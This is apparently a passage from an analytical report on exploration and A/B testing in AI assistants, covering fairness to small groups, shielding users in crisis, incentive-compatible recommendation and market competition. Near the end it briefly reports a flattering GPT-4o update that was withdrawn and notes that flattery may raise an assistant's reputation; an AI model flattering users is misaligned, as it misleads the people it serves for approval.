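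An organization that waits and shares no data resembles the free rider in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018). That paper proves that someone who can see another person's results can keep their own regret below a fixed limit if that person follows a standard upper-confidence-bound rule. There are good reasons to let organizations keep their data private, since their staff may discuss patients or clients. But the assistant may then suit them less well, because it learns mainly from other people's preferences. For example, a law firm may get long, friendly answers because users at home like them.

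### Small languages

OpenAI's account of its data controls doesn't distinguish between languages, so any effect on speakers of small languages has to be inferred. Suppose an assistant has 5 million users who write in English and 100,000 who write in Icelandic. Telling a 70% approval rate from a 68% one takes about 16,800 users in either language. That is 0.3% of the English speakers but 17% of the Icelandic speakers, so an Icelandic speaker would be 50 times as likely to be in a test. The developer could instead give everyone the version that English speakers prefer, but that version might work less well in Icelandic.

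*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) studies the related problem of learning which of several classifiers works well and fairly for two groups. The paper's upper limit on regret rises as the smaller group gets rarer, and regret usually rose in its simulations too. When the smaller group made up 1% of cases, only about 500 of the 50,000 rounds involved it. On three of the datasets, when the smaller group was very rare, no method had settled on a classifier by the end.

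People who belong to two groups can do worse still. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) gives an abstract example that fits an assistant with two possible answers, X and Y. Suppose 80% of users are English-speaking programmers, who always like X and never like Y. Another 10% are Spanish-speaking programmers and the last 10% are other Spanish speakers. Neither of these groups ever likes X, but the programmers like Y 50% of the time and the others like it 60% of the time. A simple system that scores answers by group learns that programmers like X and keeps showing it to the Spanish-speaking ones. It loses about five good answers per 100 users, however long it runs. Learning about each combination of groups separately would fix this, but would leave even less data for each one.

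### Equal chances and unequal injuries

Developers can defend a simple A/B test that includes everyone as fair because each user has the same chance of getting the worse version. That defense doesn't generally hold for adaptive tests. *Fair Adaptive Experiments* warns that in these tests the chances may differ drastically between groups. Picard argues that adaptive tests could still be fairer to the people in them, because an algorithm can steer each person away from options that seem to suit them badly.

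Even when all users are equally likely to get a bad answer, some are more likely to be harmed by it. Suppose a trial version of a coding assistant deletes a user's files once in 1,000 uses, and 90% of users have backups. A million uses would cause about 1,000 deletions. About 900 of them would be a nuisance, and the other 100 would destroy the work of users without backups. Those users tend to be less experienced, so they are also less likely to notice a dangerous command before running it.

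A test that is trivial for one user can threaten another's income. Imperial College London describes research on an online work platform that experimented on its users without telling them. The constant changes affected people's chances of finding work and earning money, often with no redress, and some came to feel like "lab rats or guinea pigs". Someone using an assistant to plan a holiday can easily ignore a bad answer, but a freelance programmer who loses a day to one may miss a deadline.

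Heavy users are also more exposed. If each query has a 1% chance of getting a trial answer, someone who asks 2,000 questions a month sees about 20 trial answers, while someone who asks 10 will probably see none. Assigning people to the test instead of queries gives both users the same 1% chance of being selected, but the heavy user, if selected, gets 2,000 trial answers a month. Heavy users gain the most if the assistant improves, so greater exposure isn't necessarily unfair to them. The extra exposure is harder to justify if the harm builds up with use, or if bad answers drive them away before the assistant improves.

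A developer could limit this exposure by giving heavier users a lower chance of a trial answer on each query. At 0.25% per query, the person with 2,000 questions would see about five trial answers a month instead of 20. The developer would have to count each of that user's results four times to keep the test representative, which would make its estimates somewhat less precise.

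## Whether exploration can be kept to low-stakes queries and less vulnerable users

A bad answer hurts some people far more than others, so a developer could choose which users and questions get experimental answers. The developer would estimate how much harm a bad answer to each query could do and how vulnerable the person asking is, explore only where both are low, and give everyone else the baseline. This rule is meant to prevent serious losses to individual users, which a floor on total reward allows when gains for many others offset them.

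### A rule with two limits

Let s be the stakes of a query on a scale from 0 to 10, and v the estimated chance that the user is in crisis. The developer sets a limit for each, s₀ and v₀, and a maximum exploration rate ε₀. The chance that an experimental version answers the query is then

ε = ε₀ × (1 − s/s₀) if s < s₀ and v < v₀

ε = 0 otherwise

Suppose ε₀ is 1%, s₀ is 4 and v₀ is 1%. Someone asks for help shortening a job application. A classifier, a model that sorts queries into categories, rates the stakes (s) at 1 and the chance of a crisis (v) at 0.1%. Both are below their limits, so the system sets ε to 1% × (1 − 1/4), or 0.75%, and draws a random number to decide which version answers. The user then asks how to explain a year off work with severe depression. The classifier raises v to 3%, which is over the limit, so ε falls to zero and the baseline answers from then on. The developer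 could also keep this user out of tests for the next few weeks.

Such limits would rule out exploration on many everyday questions. A wrong answer to the undo query can delete a week of work, so a careful classifier might rate the query's stakes at 5. The developer would then have to compare answers A and B without testing them on users.

### How many people a classifier would miss

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used that figure ten months later. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's method can count one person more than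 once. The table applies OpenAI's shares to that total, assuming that the developer tests a new version on 1% of users and that the classifier misses one person in ten.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | In the test with no exclusions | In the test because the classifier missed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 1,800 |
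| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 8,400 | 840 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 1,800 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the test would include at most 4,440 people with any of them each week. Ten such tests on separate groups of users would include ten times as many.

The experiment hurts these people only if the experimental version gives them worse answers than the baseline would. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. If an experimental version were worse than the baseline by the same 14 percentage points, and each of the 1,800 people in the first row got one relevant answer, about 250 more of them would get a bad one. The real number would probably be lower, since most conversations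 are easier than those tests.

A developer can miss fewer people by accepting more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the users who show no suicidal signs, that would be about 12 million people, over seven times as many as it flagged correctly. Staff couldn't check them all by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages. So many false alarms would be a serious problem for a system that alerted parents or called for help, but in an experiment a false alarm only means that someone gets the baseline. If flagging a tenth of all users raised detection from 90% to 99%, the number missed would fall from 1,800 to 180, and the test would still have almost 11 million users. A developer should therefore set the classifier to flag users much more readily for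 experiments than for interventions.

Without such caution, a classifier may miss more than one person in ten. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that OpenAI's classifier sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because it underestimated the severity. The people it misses probably describe their distress indirectly, and an experimental version of the assistant could easily overlook the same hints. OpenAI's 0.15% figure also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out some people in danger.

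### What Microsoft and OpenAI do

Microsoft's bandit service, Azure AI Personalizer, chose which product, article or message to show each visitor to a website or app. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* tells developers to consider where exploration might cause harm, and to think carefully before personalizing consequential or irreversible choices. It advises against using the service to rank loans or insurance, and recommends removing any option that should not be shown, such as an unsuitable film for a child. This advice mattered because exploration could be frequent. Microsoft gives the example of starting at 30% and later reducing it to 10%. The service also had an apprentice mode, in which the model trained without affecting what visitors saw. Developers were responsible for following the guidance. Microsoft scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026.

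OpenAI already sorts conversations and users in ways the two-limit rule would need. In September 2025, it began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also predicts which users are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically gives a version with stronger protections to these users and to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17.

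OpenAI presents these measures as part of its ordinary service and doesn't say whether they keep anyone out of an A/B test. Excluding people should be technically simple, since OpenAI already shows no ads to accounts in ChatGPT for Teens and could turn off experiments for them in the same way. The research on voice assistants comes closer to the proposal because it limited policy changes more tightly for shopping than for entertainment, but it used recorded decisions.

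Routing can also hide the harm a test causes. Suppose 2 in 10,000 users of the baseline and 4 in 10,000 users of the experimental version enter a crisis during a test. If the classifier flags all of these users, and the developer drops each one from the results as soon as it does, both groups will appear to have had no crises. The developer therefore has to keep following everyone who was in the test at the start, including those it has since returned to the baseline.

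### Late signs and hidden stakes

Danger may become clear only partway through a conversation, or across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. For example, a question about finding a new home for a dog may come from someone who is moving, or from someone who wrote the day before that they saw no future for themselves.

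Suppose 30% of the 18,000 people with suicidal signs in the unrestricted test show none until the experimental version has begun to answer them. No classifier could have excluded those 5,400 people in time. If the classifier also misses a tenth of the other 12,600, the experimental version answers 6,660 people with suicidal signs, compared with 1,800 if all of them had shown signs from the start. Returning them to the baseline once the signs appear wouldn't undo the earlier answers, and Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models mid-conversation can itself change performance.

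To recognize these cases sooner, OpenAI has a model write safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so it is unclear how often the model still responds unsafely in such cases.

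The subject of a query is also an unreliable guide to its stakes. Someone who asks how to convert milligrams to millilitres may be doing homework or about to give a child medicine. A request to tidy up a spreadsheet may involve a company's payroll. The developer of a coding agent can judge stakes by the action instead of the query, and let an experimental version read files but not delete them or change a live database. A chatbot's developer has less control, because the user carries out the advice.

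### Finding vulnerable people means profiling everyone

To exclude vulnerable people from exploration, a developer has to screen all its users. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates age from signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. Adults who don't want OpenAI to do this can verify their age instead, but that means giving more personal information to an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie or a government ID.

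OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction isn't perfect, and an outside test suggests it can miss even obvious cases. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts as adults and used them for many days. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged their age.

A record of who seems suicidal would be more sensitive than a record of who seems to be 15. OpenAI keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Choosing participants for experiments would be a new purpose for them, even if the aim was to exclude vulnerable users.

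Developers could avoid keeping records on users by excluding whole topics from exploration, such as health, relationships and companionship. Someone in crisis might still get an experimental answer about a recipe, but it would rarely do much harm. Excluding topics works less well for a change that affects every conversation, such as a warmer tone.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Users can become dependent through exchanges that each look harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, so most messages from those users may look ordinary. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's effects on some users lasted for weeks or months.

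The two-limit rule checks each query separately, so it can't prevent this. Suppose each answer in a warmer tone has an expected cost of 0.01 on the 10-point scale. Every one of them is far below the limit of 4, but someone who receives 2,000 accumulates a cost of 20. The developer could instead limit each user's running total:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ S

Here the sum covers every experimental answer the user has received. With S = 4, this user would leave the test after 400 answers. But the developer would need to know in advance how much each answer harms the user, and could learn this only from a long study.

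Time spent is a cruder measure, but it doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% had used it continuously for over three hours, according to OpenAI's first report on teenagers, as described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). A developer could stop exploring on anyone who reached a set number of hours. This would protect some of the people most at risk of dependence, but the developer would then have no evidence of how the new version affects them.

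### What exclusion leaves untested

Medicine has also lacked evidence about vulnerable patients, sometimes because trials excluded them. In the 1950s, doctors gave newborn babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol without knowing how slowly their bodies would clear it, and some died from doses that seemed right for their weight. In 1977, with the thalidomide disaster in mind, the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. It withdrew the advice in 1993, partly because doctors lacked evidence on how drugs affected women. The first large trials of COVID-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women, who then had no trial results for people like them when deciding whether to be vaccinated.

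Excluding vulnerable users from tests of an assistant could have a similar effect, because they will get the new version once the developer releases it to everyone. Suppose again that the new version gives bad answers to users who show signs of being suicidal 14 percentage points more often than the old one does. In a week, an unrestricted 1% test would give a bad answer to about 2,500 more of these users, and a full release would give one to about 252,000 more. Excluding them from the test protects them only if the developer has another way to find the fault before release.

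A developer can correct for exploring less often on some queries by giving their results more weight, but this doesn't work if it never explores on those queries. It would then have to assume that what works for a cover letter also works for someone in despair. Microsoft saw a similar danger in recommending schools and courses, where too little exploration could spread biases and leave people unaware of other options.

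Keeping excluded users on the old version permanently would protect them from new faults but deny them improvements. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If OpenAI had kept some users on GPT-4o for their safety, they would have missed this improvement.

The comparison with medicine is limited because an expert can read an assistant's answer before any user does, while doctors can't see how a drug affects newborns without giving it to some. Much of the missing evidence can therefore come from people who aren't in danger.

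### Testing serious cases without ordinary users

Expert review needs few answers to find a large fault. If reviewers always judge correctly, it takes about 105 answers per version to distinguish a version that gives good answers 91% of the time from one that does so 77% of the time. But the psychiatrists and psychologists who assessed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each response is either good or bad and reviewers make mistakes independently, 74% agreement means that each reviewer is right about 85% of the time. With one reviewer per answer, the comparison would then take about 320 answers per version. A small team could review these in a few days, but the results would show only whether an answer looks right to an expert, not what someone in distress would do after reading it.

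Testers can also pose as vulnerable users. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent sent no alerts when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

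According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, because alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough. The dispute shows how hard it is to imitate a real user whose account has months of history, but the testers found possible faults without putting a child at risk.

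A developer who still wants evidence from real users could remove any answer whose estimated harm is above a limit, then choose at random from the rest. For someone who mentions suicide, every remaining answer might have to take the danger seriously and give a crisis line. The test could compare offering the number at once with first asking whether the person is safe. If clinicians disagree about which is better, the two answers may also be in equipoise.

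This safeguard works best together with exclusion. Suppose 5% of an experimental version's answers would be unsafe for people in crisis. If each of the 1,800 people the classifier missed got one answer from that version, about 90 of those answers would be unsafe. A check that usually catches nine in ten unsafe answers would leave about 9, provided it didn't miss the same hints as the classifier. The check can't detect whether hundreds of individually acceptable answers will together make someone dependent on the assistant.

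Slow harm of that kind calls for a supervised trial with consent, in which clinicians follow participants for months and can step in if someone gets worse. People in an acute crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent, so researchers would need to recruit participants while they were well, perhaps through clinics where they already receive care. Each participant could also name someone for researchers to contact in an emergency, similar to the planned trusted-contact feature described in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A few hundred participants might be enough to show whether a warmer assistant makes people more dependent on it, but would be far too few to measure a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

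## What competition does to exploration

Users who dislike an assistant's answer can ignore it or take their next question to a rival. This freedom could protect them from developers who explore too much, but it could also keep developers from exploring enough to find better answers. Economists and computer scientists have studied both possibilities, starting with the case of a single provider whose users may reject its suggestions.

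### Persuading users to try something

In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) consider users who arrive one at a time, choose once between two options, and care only about their own result. Each option has a fixed value that nobody knows at first. In the paper's example, option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and option 2 anything from −5 to 5, so on average they are worth 2 and 0.

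The first user picks option 1. If the provider publishes the result, the second user tries option 2 only if option 1 was worth less than 0, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise everyone keeps picking option 1, even if option 2 is better. Under full transparency, users therefore choose greedily even though nobody makes them.

The provider can get more exploration by keeping the result to itself and only recommending an option. Suppose it recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1 was worth less than 1. This user can infer only that option 1 is worth between −1 and 1, so they expect 0 on average from either option and have no reason to refuse. The chance that they try option 2 doubles to one in three.

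The third user is easier to persuade, because a recommendation of option 2 may now mean that the second user tried it and did well. The provider can now explore if option 1 was worth up to about 2.46. (The paper gives 3.23, because its calculation leaves out the chance that option 2 turned out worse.) Continuing this way, the provider can try option 2 by the sixth user at the latest, whatever option 1 was worth, and give everyone after that the better option.

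Real results are noisier, so a single try doesn't settle an option's value. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, deal with this by hiding exploration in a crowd. The provider first collects results on option 1. It then takes users in groups of L, picks one of them at random to try option 2, and recommends whichever option looks better to the rest. Users will comply if

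L ≥ 1 + (m₁ − m₂)/G

Here m₁ and m₂ are the values that users initially expect from the two options. G is the average amount by which option 2 will look better than option 1 once the results on option 1 are known, counting cases where it doesn't look better as zero. In the example, option 1 has a one-in-six chance of being worth less than 0, and its average value in that case is −0.5, so G is 1/12 and L is 25.

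When the provider recommends option 2, there is a five-in-six chance that option 1 turned out worse, in which case option 2 is better by 0.5 on average. There is a one-in-six chance that the provider is exploring, in which case option 2 is worse by 2.5 on average. The expected gain and loss cancel exactly, so the user is willing to follow the recommendation. If the provider explored on more than one user in 25, users would refuse.

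The limit depends heavily on how sure users are. Suppose users expect answer A to satisfy 70% of people and answer B to satisfy 60%. Suppose also that their uncertainty about A follows a bell curve, and that the developer has since measured A's true satisfaction rate.

| Standard deviation of users' beliefs about A | Exploratory recommendations of B |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1 in 13 |
| 5 percentage points | 1 in about 240 |
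| 2.5 percentage points | 1 in about 560,000 |

If users already know that A satisfies 70% and expect less from B, as in the undo example, no result about A can change their minds. G is then zero, and no recommendation will persuade them to try B.

### The cost in extra users

Sellke and Slivkins (2020) found in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that this persuasion is mostly a problem at the start. Once the provider has enough results on every option, users have good reason to follow the recommendations of ordinary Thompson sampling. Their freedom to refuse therefore lengthens the initial period by a fixed number of users, and the resulting loss doesn't keep growing. During this period, the paper's method explores rarely at first and then more often, because each new result gives the provider more private information to use in persuading the next user.

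The number of extra users typically grows as a power of the number of options, but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. If users expect the same from every option, Thompson sampling needs no preparation. This would apply to two model versions that look equally good beforehand, so users would have little reason to refuse a test of them.

The results assume that users' beliefs about each option are independent and that the provider knows those beliefs. Researchers are trying to relax both assumptions. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) covers options whose rewards depend on shared features, and *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) is an attempt to remove the need for the provider to know users' beliefs.

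### Consent from people who know less

The obvious objection is that the scheme works only because the provider withholds information. A provider who knows that option 1 is worth 2.5 still recommends option 2 to some users, who would refuse if they knew this too. The fiduciary promise would forbid this, because it is based on what the system knows. Kremer and colleagues give the example of the navigation app Waze, whose co-founder acknowledged that it sometimes sends drivers down a route because it has no information about it. They write that the app must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers.

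Mansour and colleagues defend the scheme as fair because users can ignore the recommendation and none expects to lose by following it. They also note that clinical trials don't normally tell patients the results so far. But in a trial in equipoise, experts don't agree that any of the treatments is worse, whereas this provider may be recommending an option it expects to be much worse.

A stronger defence is that the provider doesn't have to hide the rule. The calculation assumes that users know how the provider makes its recommendations, so the provider could announce that one user in 25 will get an exploratory recommendation and keep only the results private. This would be far more informative than a line in the terms of service. Few people would do the calculation, though, and users who compared their experiences online could work out the results. An assistant also usually gives an answer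 directly rather than recommending one for users to accept or refuse, and many users can't judge the answer until they have acted on it.

### When users can go elsewhere

*Competing Bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) introduced a second provider, so that two firms face the same bandit problem and each user chooses between them. A firm learns only from its own users, so when it loses users it also loses data. A later paper, also called *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020), combines the theory with simulations. Each firm commits to one learning algorithm in advance and tries to attract as many users as possible, without competing on price.

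In the theory, users know both algorithms but not the firms' results. If every user goes to the firm where they expect the better answer, both firms should be greedy. Suppose the firms behave identically until one tries an uncertain answer. The next user expects slightly less from that firm and goes to its rival. The exploring firm gets no new data, so it looks no better to later users and never recovers.

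The outcome changes if a few users choose a firm at random. The exploring firm then keeps learning from them, and if its algorithm is good enough, it eventually wins all the users who care about quality. But an exploring firm can lose to an otherwise identical firm that makes the greedy choice slightly more often, so each firm has an incentive to explore a little less than its rival. Better algorithms win more easily when users' choices respond gradually to differences in quality. If everyone chose at random, neither firm would gain users by improving. Moderate competition therefore encourages exploration more than intense competition or none.

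The simulations use 2,000 users, ten possible answers and 1,000 randomly drawn sets of approval rates for each type of problem. The simulated users don't know which algorithm each firm uses, and they choose the firm whose last 100 users were more satisfied. Before the competition starts, each firm serves some users on its own, which gives it data and a reputation. The table shows how many users chose the firm using Thompson sampling over the greedy one.

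| Approval rates of the ten answers | After 20 early users each | After 250 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

A firm that explores loses when the firms start with little data and some answers are very bad, because the bad answers damage its reputation before it can benefit from what it has learned. In the top-left case, at least half of the runs ended with all 2,000 users choosing the same firm. Slivkins calls the process behind such results a death spiral, in which a firm loses users, learns more slowly and then loses more users.

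A few users who choose at random help the exploring firm here too, but slowly. When 10% of users did so in the top-left case, the firm's share was 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without them, it stayed at about 30%.

### Why the first firm can afford to explore

A firm that enters the market early can explore while users have nowhere else to go. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users on problems where many answers are very good or very bad.

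| Newcomer's algorithm | Newcomer's share if the first firm explores | Newcomer's share if the first firm is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 17% |
| Greedy | 12% | 30% |

The first firm does better by exploring, whatever the newcomer does. The newcomer does better by being greedy, which means always giving the answer that looks best so far, because a period of bad answers would lose it users while they compare it with an established rival. This result for the newcomer doesn't hold when one answer succeeds 70% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, since exploring then never produces a terrible answer.

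Aridor and colleagues then separated the effect of the first firm's data from that of its reputation. When both firms started together, a greedy firm won about 69% of users from an exploring one. The greedy firm's share fell to 34% when its rival had only a better-established reputation, and to 15% when its rival had only the extra data, so data was the larger advantage for a firm that explored. Users also did better when one firm had a head start than when both started together, because at least one firm was exploring. Adding more greedy firms didn't help users.

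A newcomer may also be able to learn from its rivals' models. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies firms whose users have different needs and choose partly by habit. Each firm gets data only from its existing users and improves its model for them. When habit decides at least half of users' choices, a firm can end up serving its own users perfectly and the rest of the population arbitrarily badly. The paper proposes letting a firm send questions to its rivals' models and train on their answers. This works if the firm knows which rival is the market leader, or if most of its rivals' models are good.

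Copying in this way could replace some of an assistant developer's exploration on users. But a rival's model can't supply an answer it has never found, so somebody still has to explore.

### How easily people change assistants

The best evidence on switching comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the bank card transactions of 174 million US consumers. About 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers were still with it a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases. These figures suggest that users can leave easily, but they don't show why people left. Some may have moved to the provider's free plan, and the rise around releases suggests that new models attracted people, who may not have left because of a bad answer.

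People with free accounts don't even have a subscription to cancel. In a Taiwanese government survey from May 2026, 76.7% of them said they would switch to another free service if quality fell, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch*. The question was hypothetical, and people often stay with a service longer than they expect to.

Many people don't have to switch, because they already use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users used two or more. In PYMNTS's survey for *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot, so at least three in ten must have used more than one, although the article concludes that most people start with one and try no others. Egan and colleagues also found that using several paid services was common, though it became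 less so as each service added capabilities.

Using a second assistant can protect people from a bad answer without their having to abandon the first. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, pastes ChatGPT's answers into Gemini to look for supporting evidence, then asks ChatGPT whether the evidence is right. Using more than one assistant also makes exploration safer for developers. Someone who prefers one assistant but sends some questions to another has much the same effect as the random users in the simulations, because the less popular firm keeps getting data.

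Businesses that build on AI models are closer to the demanding users in the theory. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that they quickly adopt better models, even from providers that haven't led before, and that one app often uses several models. But OpenAI doesn't train on these customers' data by default, so they push it to improve quality but contribute little to what it learns.

Habit and saved memory, however, make users less likely to leave. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences can often give better answers than a rival that knows nothing about them, so the user may tolerate some exploration before leaving. ChatGPT's churn was 25%, against 36% for Claude, and was the lowest among the apps compared in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Even so, ChatGPT's share of global users had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, according to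 PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*.

The market seems to lie between the theory's extremes, in the range where exploration can benefit a firm. Large developers also have far more early data than the simulated firms had, which puts them nearer to the right-hand column of the first simulation table. A small newcomer is in a weaker position, and its users may also be quicker to leave, since more of them have already left another assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 31% of Claude's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's, although only 45 respondents used Claude.

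### Exploration that nobody notices

In the simulations, users punish exploration because a firm's reputation reflects its recent answers. Users of AI assistants have much less information to judge a developer by. If a developer gives 1% of users a version that satisfies 68% of them instead of 70%, its overall approval rate falls by 0.02 percentage points. Even a version that satisfies only 50% lowers the overall rate by 0.2 points. No reviewer would detect either change, so the developer risks almost nothing by running the test.

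Users also cannot work out from their own experience which assistant is better. Someone who asks 2,000 questions a month, split equally between two assistants, would need more than eight months to collect the 16,800 answers needed to tell 70% from 68%. Someone who asks 10 a month would need 140 years. A simulated reputation based on each firm's last 100 users would rank the better version first only about 62% of the time.

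Users react to changes they can see. An Anthropic engineer ended the Claude Code test after a complaint about shorter plans, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of public ridicule. Neither case shows that customers were leaving, but both suggest that developers respond quickly when a fault becomes embarrassing. Competition therefore probably limits exploration that users notice, and a developer with impatient users may do too little of it.

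Competition offers users much less protection against harm that they don't notice or that they enjoy. A version that severely harms one more person in 10,000 will hardly affect an assistant's reputation unless the cases reach the press. Flattery may even improve that reputation, so a developer who rejected a version like the flattering GPT-4o on principle could lose users to a rival who didn't.

Competition may also push developers toward tests that users don't notice. A developer worried about losing users has a reason to prefer a silent A/B test to a side-by-side comparison, which users notice and may resent. Disclosing tests could also drive users to rivals that run just as many without telling them. A disclosure rule for all providers would remove that disadvantage.
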